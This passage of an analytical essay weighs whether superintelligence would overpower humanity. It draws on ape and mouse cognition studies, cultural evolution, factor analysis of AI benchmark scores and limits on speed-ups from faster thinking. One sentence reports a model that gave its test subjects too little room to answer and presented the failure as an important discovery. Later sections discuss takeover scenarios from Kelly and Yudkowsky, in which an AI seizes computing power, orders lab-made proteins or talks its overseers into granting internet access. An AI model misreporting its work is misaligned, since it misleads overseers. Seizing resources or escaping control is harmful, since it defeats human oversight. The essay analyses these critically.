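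*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the same website, describes what Yudkowsky and Soares think the gap consists of. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea's surface. People have travelled faster and deeper in machines, although none of their distant ancestors needed to. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore judge how general a mind is by how much it can learn, not by how much it knows. In their example, one newcomer to a town memorises the routes to a few shops while another studies a map. The one who studied the map can find the way anywhere, though the other may be quicker on the memorised routes. They concede that nobody has a mature theory for measuring generality in this way.

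Nobody travelled faster than a diving falcon or deeper than a sperm whale until the twentieth century, and those who did relied on the work of thousands of engineers. These feats depended at least as much on what people already knew as on how well any one of them could learn.

### Toddlers and apes

One way to separate the two is to test people before they have learned much. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as finding a reward hidden under a cup after the experimenter had moved the cups. Others were social, such as working out what an adult was trying to do. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children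 should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward as it changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a noise to locate a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
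| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what someone meant to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children scored about the same as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and about twice as high on social ones. Much of the social gap comes from copying, which had only three trials but made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead on social tasks would be about 20 points instead of 38.

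Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people are born with special skills for learning from others, which later help them acquire everything else. They also mention that people may instead be set apart by a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, since the children did better at three of the four tasks about causes. The experimenters were human, which may have favoured the children, although apes in earlier studies did no better on such tasks with their own kind.

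The tie on physical tasks is easy to overrate, because children of two and a half have most of their mental development ahead of them, while few ten-year-old chimpanzees will go on to learn arithmetic. Schooling explains part of the children's later progress, and many more years of brain development may also explain part of it. One round of tests at one age can't separate the two.

The scores are also a poor guide to power. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than apes', got largely comparable results on these tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, by another team, reports the same for ravens. Either these species differ less than people tend to think, or the tasks don't test the abilities that matter most.

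### A general factor in other animals

If one thing drives performance in every domain (step 2), other animals might also show a general factor like the one in people. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed the evidence for this in *The evolution of general intelligence* and found it strongest in mice. Mice that learn one kind of task quickly tend to learn others quickly too, and a general factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the differences in their performance.

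Researchers have also trained mice on working-memory tasks, an experiment that is hard to do with people. The mice's scores on the general factor rose, mainly because they became better at ignoring distractions. This is better evidence for a common cause than any correlation, because changing one process improved performance on several tasks. It also fits Kovacs and Conway's view of attention as a bottleneck.

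The results for chimpanzees conflict. In 2010 Herrmann's group analysed 15 of their 16 tasks and found no general factor in either the chimpanzees or the children. Hopkins, Russell and Schaeffer tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 similar tasks and reported in *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable* (2014) that some of the same genes seemed to affect different abilities. Hopkins told The Conversation that chimpanzees appear to have an underlying *g*. Retests of 86 of the animals two years later gave stable results.

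Part of the conflict comes from the statistics. Herrmann's group sorted the tasks into domains before looking for factors. Burkart and colleagues point out that Hopkins's own data contain a general factor before "rotation", a standard procedure that makes separate factors stand out, but seem to contain none after it. The 2010 analysis also found no general factor in two-year-old children. Tests on people produce one so reliably that the tasks may have been bad at detecting it, or two-year-olds may not have much of one yet, as mutualism would predict.

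Press reports said that genes explain about half of the variation in chimpanzee intelligence. The Language Log post *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* argues that the study they covered supports a smaller role for genes. The figure of about half applies to variation in a general factor, which covers only part of the differences in ability between animals.

*Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (Bohn, Völter and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans repeatedly over a year and a half. Apes that did well on one non-social task tended to do well on others, but scores on social tasks didn't correlate with one another or with anything else. Bohn told Neuroscience News, for *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, that the clusters expected from human psychology were missing, and stressed that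 the sample was small. If the result holds up, abilities don't all correlate even in our closest relatives, and there is less reason to expect them to in a machine.

Comparing whole species gives more support to step 1. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis of nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, in which one factor correctly predicted 85 percent of the rankings and rose with brain size. So it may well be possible to rank primates roughly. But Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply that such a factor is a statistical abstraction, not a trait that any animal has. Thomson used dice to make the same objection about people.

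A high general factor also doesn't reliably bring success. One study of bowerbirds found that males with higher scores mated more, and another found no connection. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* found that, among the birds it studied, those with higher scores were less successful at raising young that left the nest.

### Knowledge passed down the generations

The main rival explanation of human dominance is that people inherit what earlier people worked out. The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich is its best-known advocate, and Hanson holds a similar view. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), Henrich thinks human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. In Conversations with Tyler's *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, he says that larger and better connected populations tend to have more advanced tools, and calls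 such a population a "collective brain".

Some of the evidence comes from intelligent people who lacked the right cultural knowledge. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* mentions European explorers who starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. The explorers' brains were no worse than the foragers', but they didn't know which plants to eat or how to prepare them. Cassava, a root that can release cyanide, may need ten steps of preparation. Someone who skips a step may feel fine for years, so even a genius working alone would get almost no immediate sign of the mistake.

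The reply is that only some brains can accumulate knowledge. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees with devices that transfer skills from one brain to another, and thinks the chimpanzees probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how much of the moon landing was due to brains and how much to culture, since neither alone would have been enough.

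A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose each generation discovers 1 unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share s of all it knows. Knowledge levels off at 1/(1 − s) units, where each generation loses as much as it discovers. That is 2 units if s is 50 percent, 10 if it is 90 percent, and 100 if it is 99 percent. Doubling everyone's inventiveness would only double these totals, while raising s from 90 to 99 percent, perhaps a modest change in how well the young learn from the old, would multiply the total by ten.

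A small difference in minds can therefore produce a huge difference in power, so a machine slightly better than people could be far more powerful than they are. But power doesn't grow at a constant rate per unit of intelligence, and it takes time to build up. With s at 99 percent, the species needs 69 generations, or about 1,700 years at 25 years per generation, to reach half of its 100 units.

The model also helps answer Yudkowsky's argument from brain size. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich argues that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. Once there was useful knowledge to inherit, a brain that learned well from others would have been worth the energy it used. Brains could have grown because of culture, in which case their growth wouldn't show how much a larger brain achieves without culture.

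### A machine that starts with the library

An AI system trained on humanity's writing doesn't begin where the first people did. What follows from that depends on why people dominate chimpanzees.

If humans can do more than chimpanzees mainly because each person thinks better, then the knowledge people have accumulated is helpful but not essential. A machine with a much better mind would soon go beyond that knowledge, and might leave people as far behind as chimpanzees are now.

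If humanity's advantage over other animals comes mainly from accumulated knowledge, the machine would get most of that advantage at once, rather than over thousands of years. It would probably know more than any single person, since nobody can read everything. But unlike chimpanzees, the people it faced would have the same recorded knowledge, as well as laboratories, armies and skills that nobody has written down. The machine would pull ahead only by discovering new things, and some discoveries are slow, such as finding out whether a new way of preparing cassava is safe.

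Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that learning to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain that no later mind can repeat. He answers that people may be only 1 percent of the way past that threshold. They pass on skills slowly and badly, while machines could copy themselves and might hand over complete skills, like "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins". He acknowledges the counterargument that going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot, but notes that the printing press seems to have brought large gains long after speech and writing.

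The model above somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view here, since raising s from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies knowledge by ten again. But it would also take ten times as many generations to get halfway to the new level. For machines, a "generation" might be a training run of a few months, or a few minutes in which copies exchange notes. How quickly they gained knowledge would then depend mostly on how quickly they could make discoveries worth passing on, and comparisons with chimpanzees provide no evidence about that.

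There is no fixed rate of power per unit of intelligence in human history either. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so for about 96 percent of that time everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Those foragers had brains much like ours, yet the rate calculated for a band of hunters 50,000 years ago would be very different from the rate for the engineers of the moon landing.

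The gorillas' case suggests that a dominant species needn't be fast. People took over the gorillas' habitat gradually, through farming, hunting and logging, and most had no plan concerning gorillas. The gorillas had many generations to respond, but the time didn't help them because they couldn't understand what was happening. People are in a better position as long as they can follow what a machine is doing. If they can't, years may not be enough time to respond, even if the machine works slowly.

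## What the benchmark scores of AI models show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run many AI models on the same benchmarks, so researchers can treat the models like people taking a set of tests and look for a general factor in their scores. They use the same methods that produce g from human results. If step 2 is correct and one thing drives performance everywhere, the scores should all correlate.

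However, developers design each model to beat its predecessors, often with particular benchmarks in mind, and most models have learned from much of the same internet text. Either fact could make scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together even if the abilities behind them had little in common.

### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These factors looked more like Thurstone's separate abilities than a single g.

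David Ilić and Gilles Gignac got a different answer in 2024 from a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that one factor accounted for about 66 percent of the differences in scores. Ilić and Gignac didn't want to call this factor intelligence. They thought it reflected achievement, which is closer to crystallised ability in people, and saw little sign of fluid ability.

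*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) looked at the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the differences in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. In people, one factor usually accounts for 40 or 50 percent.

It is easy to read too much into these percentages. Suppose that K tests all correlate with each other at r. The first component, which is the weighted total that captures as much of the variation as possible, then accounts for a share of

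(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5 percent of the variance in scores. It still explains 25 percent if the four tests are unrelated, but only 10 percent with ten unrelated tests. A high figure from a handful of benchmarks is therefore less impressive than the same figure from a long series of tests. The figure also tends to be higher when the models tested differ widely in ability. A sample that runs from small early models to the latest and largest is a bit like a sample of people that runs from toddlers to professors.

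### Newer models do better at everything

Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among the pupils of a primary school, because older children are taller and know more words. Among pupils of the same age, the correlation nearly disappears. A model's release date could have the same effect as a child's age, as in this made-up example with two models a year:

| Year | Model | Coding score | Writing score |
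|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | F | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, coding and writing scores correlate at 0.92, and the first component, the general factor, accounts for 96 percent of the variation. But within each year the correlation is minus 1. Someone choosing between this year's models has to give up ten points of writing to gain ten points of coding, and the general factor doesn't help them choose.

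Subtracting each year's average removes the effect of time and leaves only differences of plus or minus 5. The first component of these differences accounts for all the variation, but its loadings on coding and writing have opposite signs, so it measures whether a model is relatively better at coding or writing. A large first component is a general factor only if all its loadings have the same sign.

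Krakauer made a similar check on 19 real models, using their scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. Krakauer also fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Scores rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, and release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark.

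The remainder for each model is how far it lies above or below the line for its date. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive in these remainders, with an average of 0.71, whereas they would be negative if real models were like the ones in the example. The first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variance. So differences in release date explain only part of the general factor among these models.

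### A possible decline since 2024

The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from splitting the models by period and analysing each group separately, using four of the five benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
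| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the last period. Krakauer suggests that laboratories at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, so every ability improved together, and that the laboratories later began to specialise.

The last row is weak evidence. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would account for about 60 percent of the variation on average, so 64 percent is close to what chance would give. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test.

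The earlier drop from 92 to 80 percent is based on more models, and the general factor was clearly stronger than chance in each of those periods. But the drop may only reflect a narrower range of scores, since correlations shrink when test-takers differ less, as in studies of employees. In 2023 the sample ran from Llama 2, the weakest of the 19 models, to GPT-4. By mid-2024 the average score on the five benchmarks had risen from 59 to 80 percent, so the models were closer to the maximum and to each other.

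This problem has since worsened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Once several models score that high on a benchmark, it can't show which of them is better, let alone whether that model is also better at other tasks.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the general factor and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But removing the general factor would produce an average of about −0.25 even if there were no trade-off. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so removing it is roughly the same as subtracting each model's own average score. A model that is above its average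 on some benchmarks has to be below it on others, and with five benchmarks this makes the remaining scores correlate at about −0.25 on average.

After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, scores on the two hardest benchmarks, MATH and GPQA Diamond, were closely related, and so were scores on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and short programs. These pairings resemble the broad abilities in the middle layer of Carroll's hierarchy. But even the least related pair, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, correlated at 0.47, so a model that was good for its time at one tended to be good at the other.

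### Large models and small ones

Companies often release a large model and cheaper, smaller versions of it on the same day. The large one usually does better on most benchmarks, and controlling for release date doesn't remove that difference.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed AI models' scores on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle from a public leaderboard. A model's size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), accounted for 52 percent of the variation in scores on a puzzle about funny misspellings of names, but only 12 percent on one about who is lying. The average correlation between puzzles was 0.64. After Kearns removed the effect of size, it fell to 0.48, and a few pairs correlated slightly negatively. Most of the positive correlation between scores therefore remains after accounting for size.

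The usual kind of factor analysis gave one dominant factor, with 72 percent of the variation that the puzzles shared. Kearns concludes that this factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, because a statistical model that takes size into account gives two large factors instead, with 41 and 36 percent. But Kearns's model also stretches the scores near the top and bottom of the scale, so that going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. A version with the stretching but without size gave nearly the same result, 41 and 37 percent, so the stretching seems to have split the factor. The number of dimensions found in machine intelligence may therefore depend on how the puzzles are scored, and there is no obviously correct way to score them.

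A defender of the single-factor claim could also object to removing the effect of size at all. If making a model larger improves everything it does, size may be the common cause of those improvements rather than a nuisance that obscures general ability.

This claim has some support, because developers can train the same design at several sizes and compare the results. Like the training experiment on mice, such a comparison is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is. Kearns explains that when developers increase parameters, training data and computing power in the right proportions, models become steadily better at predicting text and at tasks such as summarising. Psychologists have no comparable way to increase a person's g and measure the effect.

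Of the evidence on AI models, these experiments best support the common-cause reading of "a single factor". But they show a common cause in how people make the models, which needn't correspond to one property inside them. Rain improves both the wheat and the beans on a farm, though the two plants share no organ. Extra size also helped far more with misspelled names than with spotting liars, so how much better the larger model is depends on the task.

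Kearns's check is hard to repeat on today's leading models because companies mostly keep the models' sizes secret. Krakauer could find parameter counts for only 13 of 39 models.

### Answers in the training text

Models that absorb more of the internet may improve on many benchmarks at once without gaining a general ability to reason, just as someone who has read more of an encyclopedia will probably do better on both history and geography quizzes. Sometimes the training text also contains the test questions. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, which should make no difference, drastically changed models' scores.

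Krakauer treats the source of these correlations as one of the main open questions about the general factor. If they come from the models' shared design, the factor is closer to a cause, but if they come from shared training text, it is closer to a summary of how much text each model was trained on.

Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation any more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's latest models solved two open problems in black hole physics, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. No training text contained those solutions. Ilić and Gignac's description of models as high achievers with little fluid ability probably fits the models of 2024 better than these.

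### Abilities the benchmarks miss

A general factor can only reflect the abilities that somebody tested. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. One was a matrix puzzle, in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and picks the missing one. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. A combined score from all three tests correlated with the standard benchmarks at 0.86.

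People solved about 81 percent of the picture puzzles but only 43 or 44 percent of a version made of letters and symbols, while models generally did better on text than on pictures. In another test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid those already known to be empty. People scored 98 percent when they had a record of their moves. Several models that also had a record scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 63 to 99 percent when the pictures came with a text description that added no new information.

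These models evidently had trouble using information in front of them, while the people mainly had trouble remembering it. For eight of the ten models, the hard conditions were not the ones that were hard for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence". If one general ability produced all the scores, the same conditions should be hard for every person or model with less of it, unless something else, such as poor vision, interferes first.

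*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, measures a broader range of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of its abilities. Its ten abilities come from the same hierarchy that psychologists use, and each is worth ten points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

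How much that zero lowers the overall score depends on how one combines the ten scores. In an ordinary average, a high score in mathematics can make up for the zero in memory. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root gives an overall score of zero. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter mentions an intermediate method that penalises uneven profiles and gives GPT-5 about 24 percent. The average is fair for a model that only has to answer separate questions. Someone who hired the model for a year would care more about memory, because skill at mathematics doesn't help a worker who can't remember the job from one day to the next.

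### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a method from item response theory, a branch of psychology that deals with how hard test questions are. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

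1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. This lets Epoch compare an early model with a recent one even if they took different tests, as long as other models link the tests together.

Suppose that a is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 160 and 120. A rise in the index from 161 to 166 increases the expected score from 52 to 65 percent on the harder benchmark, but only from 98.4 to 99.0 percent on the easier one. The index is useful for ordering models, but a five-point gain does not correspond to a fixed improvement in benchmark results. Ratios between index scores are no more meaningful than ratios between IQ scores.

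Small differences on the index mean little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. Lee also reports scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 and set a record in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

This continues a pattern that Epoch's Greg Burnham described in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The largest component of the scores was general capability. The second-largest separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Burnham named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which were typical of the first kind. Though smaller, this second component can help people choose a model for a job.

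### Models at work

Epoch has also tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October results. People graded each model's work on the criteria they would use for an employee's, and 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on ones that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported this as an important discovery about those models.

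A month later, Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Hong's test Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which was still at 65 percent. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

A 17-point gap is large, but the October test contained only 11 tasks. A model could gain 18 points on another by perfectly completing two tasks that the other failed completely. The result suggests that models with equal index scores can differ a lot at work, but a larger set of jobs would test this better.

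The Remote Labor Index is such a set, with 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each AI result with a professional's, and a model's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. The best model scored 2.5 percent when the index began. Eight months later, The Decoder reports, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. On Epoch's index, according to ProPakistani, Fable 5 was only one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.5.

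| Measure | Claude model | GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, overall | Fable 5.1: 164 | GPT-6 Astra: 166 |
| Epoch's index, software engineering | Fable 5.1: 167 | GPT-6 Astra: 164 |
| Epoch's own work, October | Fable 5.1: 65% | GPT-6 Astra: 65% |
| Epoch's own work, November | Fable 5.2: 82% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |
| Remote Labor Index, November | Fable 5.2: 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra: about 21% |

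The last row is from Anthropic's November results and compares Fable 5.2 with an older GPT model, so the two aren't evenly matched. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had tied with GPT-6 Astra at the top of Epoch's index in October, also got about 21 percent. In that case, models with equal index scores did finish about the same amount of work.

A big difference on the Remote Labor Index doesn't by itself count against a single underlying ability. Suppose a project has 30 parts and the client rejects it if any part is bad. A model that gets each part right 95 percent of the time finishes 21 percent of projects, while one that does so 97 percent of the time finishes 40 percent. A slight advantage in general ability could therefore nearly double the number of acceptable projects. This explanation works less well for Epoch's own test, where a model gets credit for each thing it does right.

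The choice of jobs can also change which model comes first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. They deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they call it bad at software engineering. A law firm and a software company could both be right to prefer different models, because which one ranks higher depends on how much weight each kind of work gets.

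Models from different generations are much easier to rank. Today's leading models beat those of 2023 on nearly every benchmark used to test both, so almost any weighting of the benchmarks would rank today's models higher. The results therefore support interpreting "a single factor" as a ranking when models are far apart, but offer little support for it among close competitors.

People are harder to place in that ranking. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether Fable 5.2 is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, and answers "almost", because it is still well behind people in parts of many tasks. Before its release, the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which very few people could do. Yet its work was worse than a professional's on nearly 59 percent of the freelance projects.

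None of this supports the multiplier reading. Factor analysis first standardises the scores, which removes their units, so a general factor can show that one model is better than another but not that it does twice as much. The Remote Labor Index has a meaningful unit, but it counts acceptable projects and doesn't measure how long they took. If one model finishes 41 percent of projects and another finishes 21 percent, the first can do about twice as many kinds of project, but Step 3 would require it to do the same project in half the time.

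## How much time faster thinking saves

According to step 3 of the argument, a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person finishes its work in a thousandth of the time. Benchmarks can't confirm this because they rarely record how long the work took. But if one treats the speed of thought separately from its quality, simple arithmetic shows when the claim could be true.

### Speed, numbers and quality

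Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A *collective* superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds, and it improves with more minds or better organisation. A *quality* superintelligence can do mental work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that chimpanzees can't. Bostrom thinks that any of the three could eventually create the others, but that until then they would be good at different things.

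According to Katja Grace's summary of the book in *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components can work about ten million times as fast as neurons. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated that actual AI models worked at only 10 to 100 times human speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty.

Grace compares one person running at ten times normal speed with ten ordinary people. The fast person finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the usual time. Ten people searching separately are only a bit quicker than one, because each has to do the whole search. People in a group also lose time explaining things to each other. Grace suspects that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can. That seems right for pure thinking, but not for jobs that tie someone to a place. For example,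 a nurse who thinks ten times as fast can still sit with only one patient overnight, while ten nurses can sit with ten.

Quality is harder to put into numbers. As Grace points out, it isn't obvious what multiplying it by ten would mean.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a share w of a job is waiting time and the rest is thinking. A machine that thinks s times as fast as a person still has to wait for w, but it needs only (1 − w)/s for the rest. It therefore finishes sooner by a factor of

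1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. A job might take 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast does the thinking in just over two hours and finishes the job in 10.09 days, 9.9 times as fast. A machine that thinks a million times as fast does the thinking in about eight seconds and finishes the job 10 times as fast. Under Step 3, the first machine would need only 2.4 hours for the whole job.

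| Share of the job spent waiting | Speed-up if thought is 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | 1,000,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However fast the thinking, the speed-up can't exceed 1/w. Step 3 holds only in the top row.

A skill at which the machine is no faster than people limits the time saved just as waiting does. If 10 of the 100 days go to checking photographs for faults, and the machine checks them at human speed, it can't finish more than 10 times sooner even if it never waits. When a job needs several skills, the machine's time for each part is the human time divided by the machine's speed at that part, and the total is the sum of these times. If the machine is a thousand times as fast as people at 80 days of the work, twice as fast at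 10 days, and has to wait for the other 10, it needs 0.08 + 5 + 10 days. It therefore finishes about 6.6 times sooner, although its average speed across the job is about 800 times a person's.

This makes the bundle view precise. If abilities don't rise together, the slowest ones soon take up nearly all the time. But a slow skill is easier to deal with than a slow experiment, because developers may be able to improve the skill, and ten copies of the machine can split the photographs and finish in a day.

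Speeding up one stage of a process often only moves the delay to another. Forward Future's *The bottleneck migrates*, a commentary on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that when Claude began producing much more of Anthropic's code, work piled up with the people who had to review it.

The formula also assumes that the machine gets nothing useful done while it waits, but it could work on something else or start many experiments on the same day. Thirty one-day experiments take a month if each depends on the result of the one before, but only a day if they are independent and there are enough laboratories. The waiting time is therefore the time taken by the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order.

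### Fewer experiments

A machine that thinks better, and not just faster, may need to wait for fewer things. Suppose the 10 days of waiting consist of four experiments that take 2.5 days each. A better thinker might choose the first experiment well enough to make the other three unnecessary. This would cut the waiting to 2.5 days and raise the maximum speedup from 10 times to 40 times. A machine that also thinks a thousand times as fast would finish the work 38.6 times as fast.

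In this example, raising the speed of thought from a thousand times a person's to a million times saves only about two hours, far less than dropping three experiments does. So once a machine thinks fast, the time it takes depends mostly on how much it can learn from each experiment and how much it can work out without one.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, thinks that thinking alone can't work out very much. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that it can solve problems. He quotes a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more, and orders proteins from laboratories by email. Two days later a courier delivers the parts of a device that can build advanced nanotechnology. Kelly instead expects little to happen on the day after a smarter-than-human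 AI appears.

Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years of "calendar time". Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations can run fast, but scientists still have to test them against the things they simulate, which run no faster. Kelly does accept that AI would speed up science and raise questions no person would think of.

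Even in the scenario he mocks, the longest step is the two days the courier takes. The scenario's author had already allowed for some waiting, so they disagree about how many such steps a discovery needs.

### The alien message

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story about how few steps might be enough. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one person in a thousand is as intelligent as Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker in code, at about one bit per second. The flickering stops after a month and a half, or about four million bits. Ten years later the stars send a second block, and so on.

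People work out that each block is a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions. They use the second picture to guess the laws of motion there, and the third to correct the guess. The fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect. They realise that our universe is a simulation, and that the aliens running it are powerful but not very bright. They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, send designs to the aliens' laboratories, and pay someone to mix the vials that arrive in the mail. The whole conversation takes three of the aliens' days and half a billion human years, so the people think roughly sixty billion times as fast as the aliens.

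Yudkowsky argues that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He thinks a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading one. He accepts that one more bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that it provides no information about things it isn't correlated with. But he thinks this limit is far above anything scientists have achieved.

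Suppose 1,024 explanations of a disease are equally likely, and each experiment takes a week and has two possible results. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 512 weeks on average. A perfect thinker would design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations, and would need ten weeks. More intelligence can't reduce the number of experiments below ten. But if the thinker can choose all ten in advance, ten laboratories can run them in the same week. To do this, the thinker could number the explanations in binary and have each experiment test one digit. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so neatly, but the example shows that a limit on how much each experiment can reveal doesn't determine how many weeks the work takes.

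The story is less convincing about how a mind chooses between hypotheses. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same fall for an apple, and no webcam could measure the difference. Amodei says today's particle physicists are in a similar position, with plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. The laws of physics may also be unusually easy to guess because they are simple. Whether a new drug damages the liver depends on many accidents of evolution, and footage of a falling apple contains almost no information about them.

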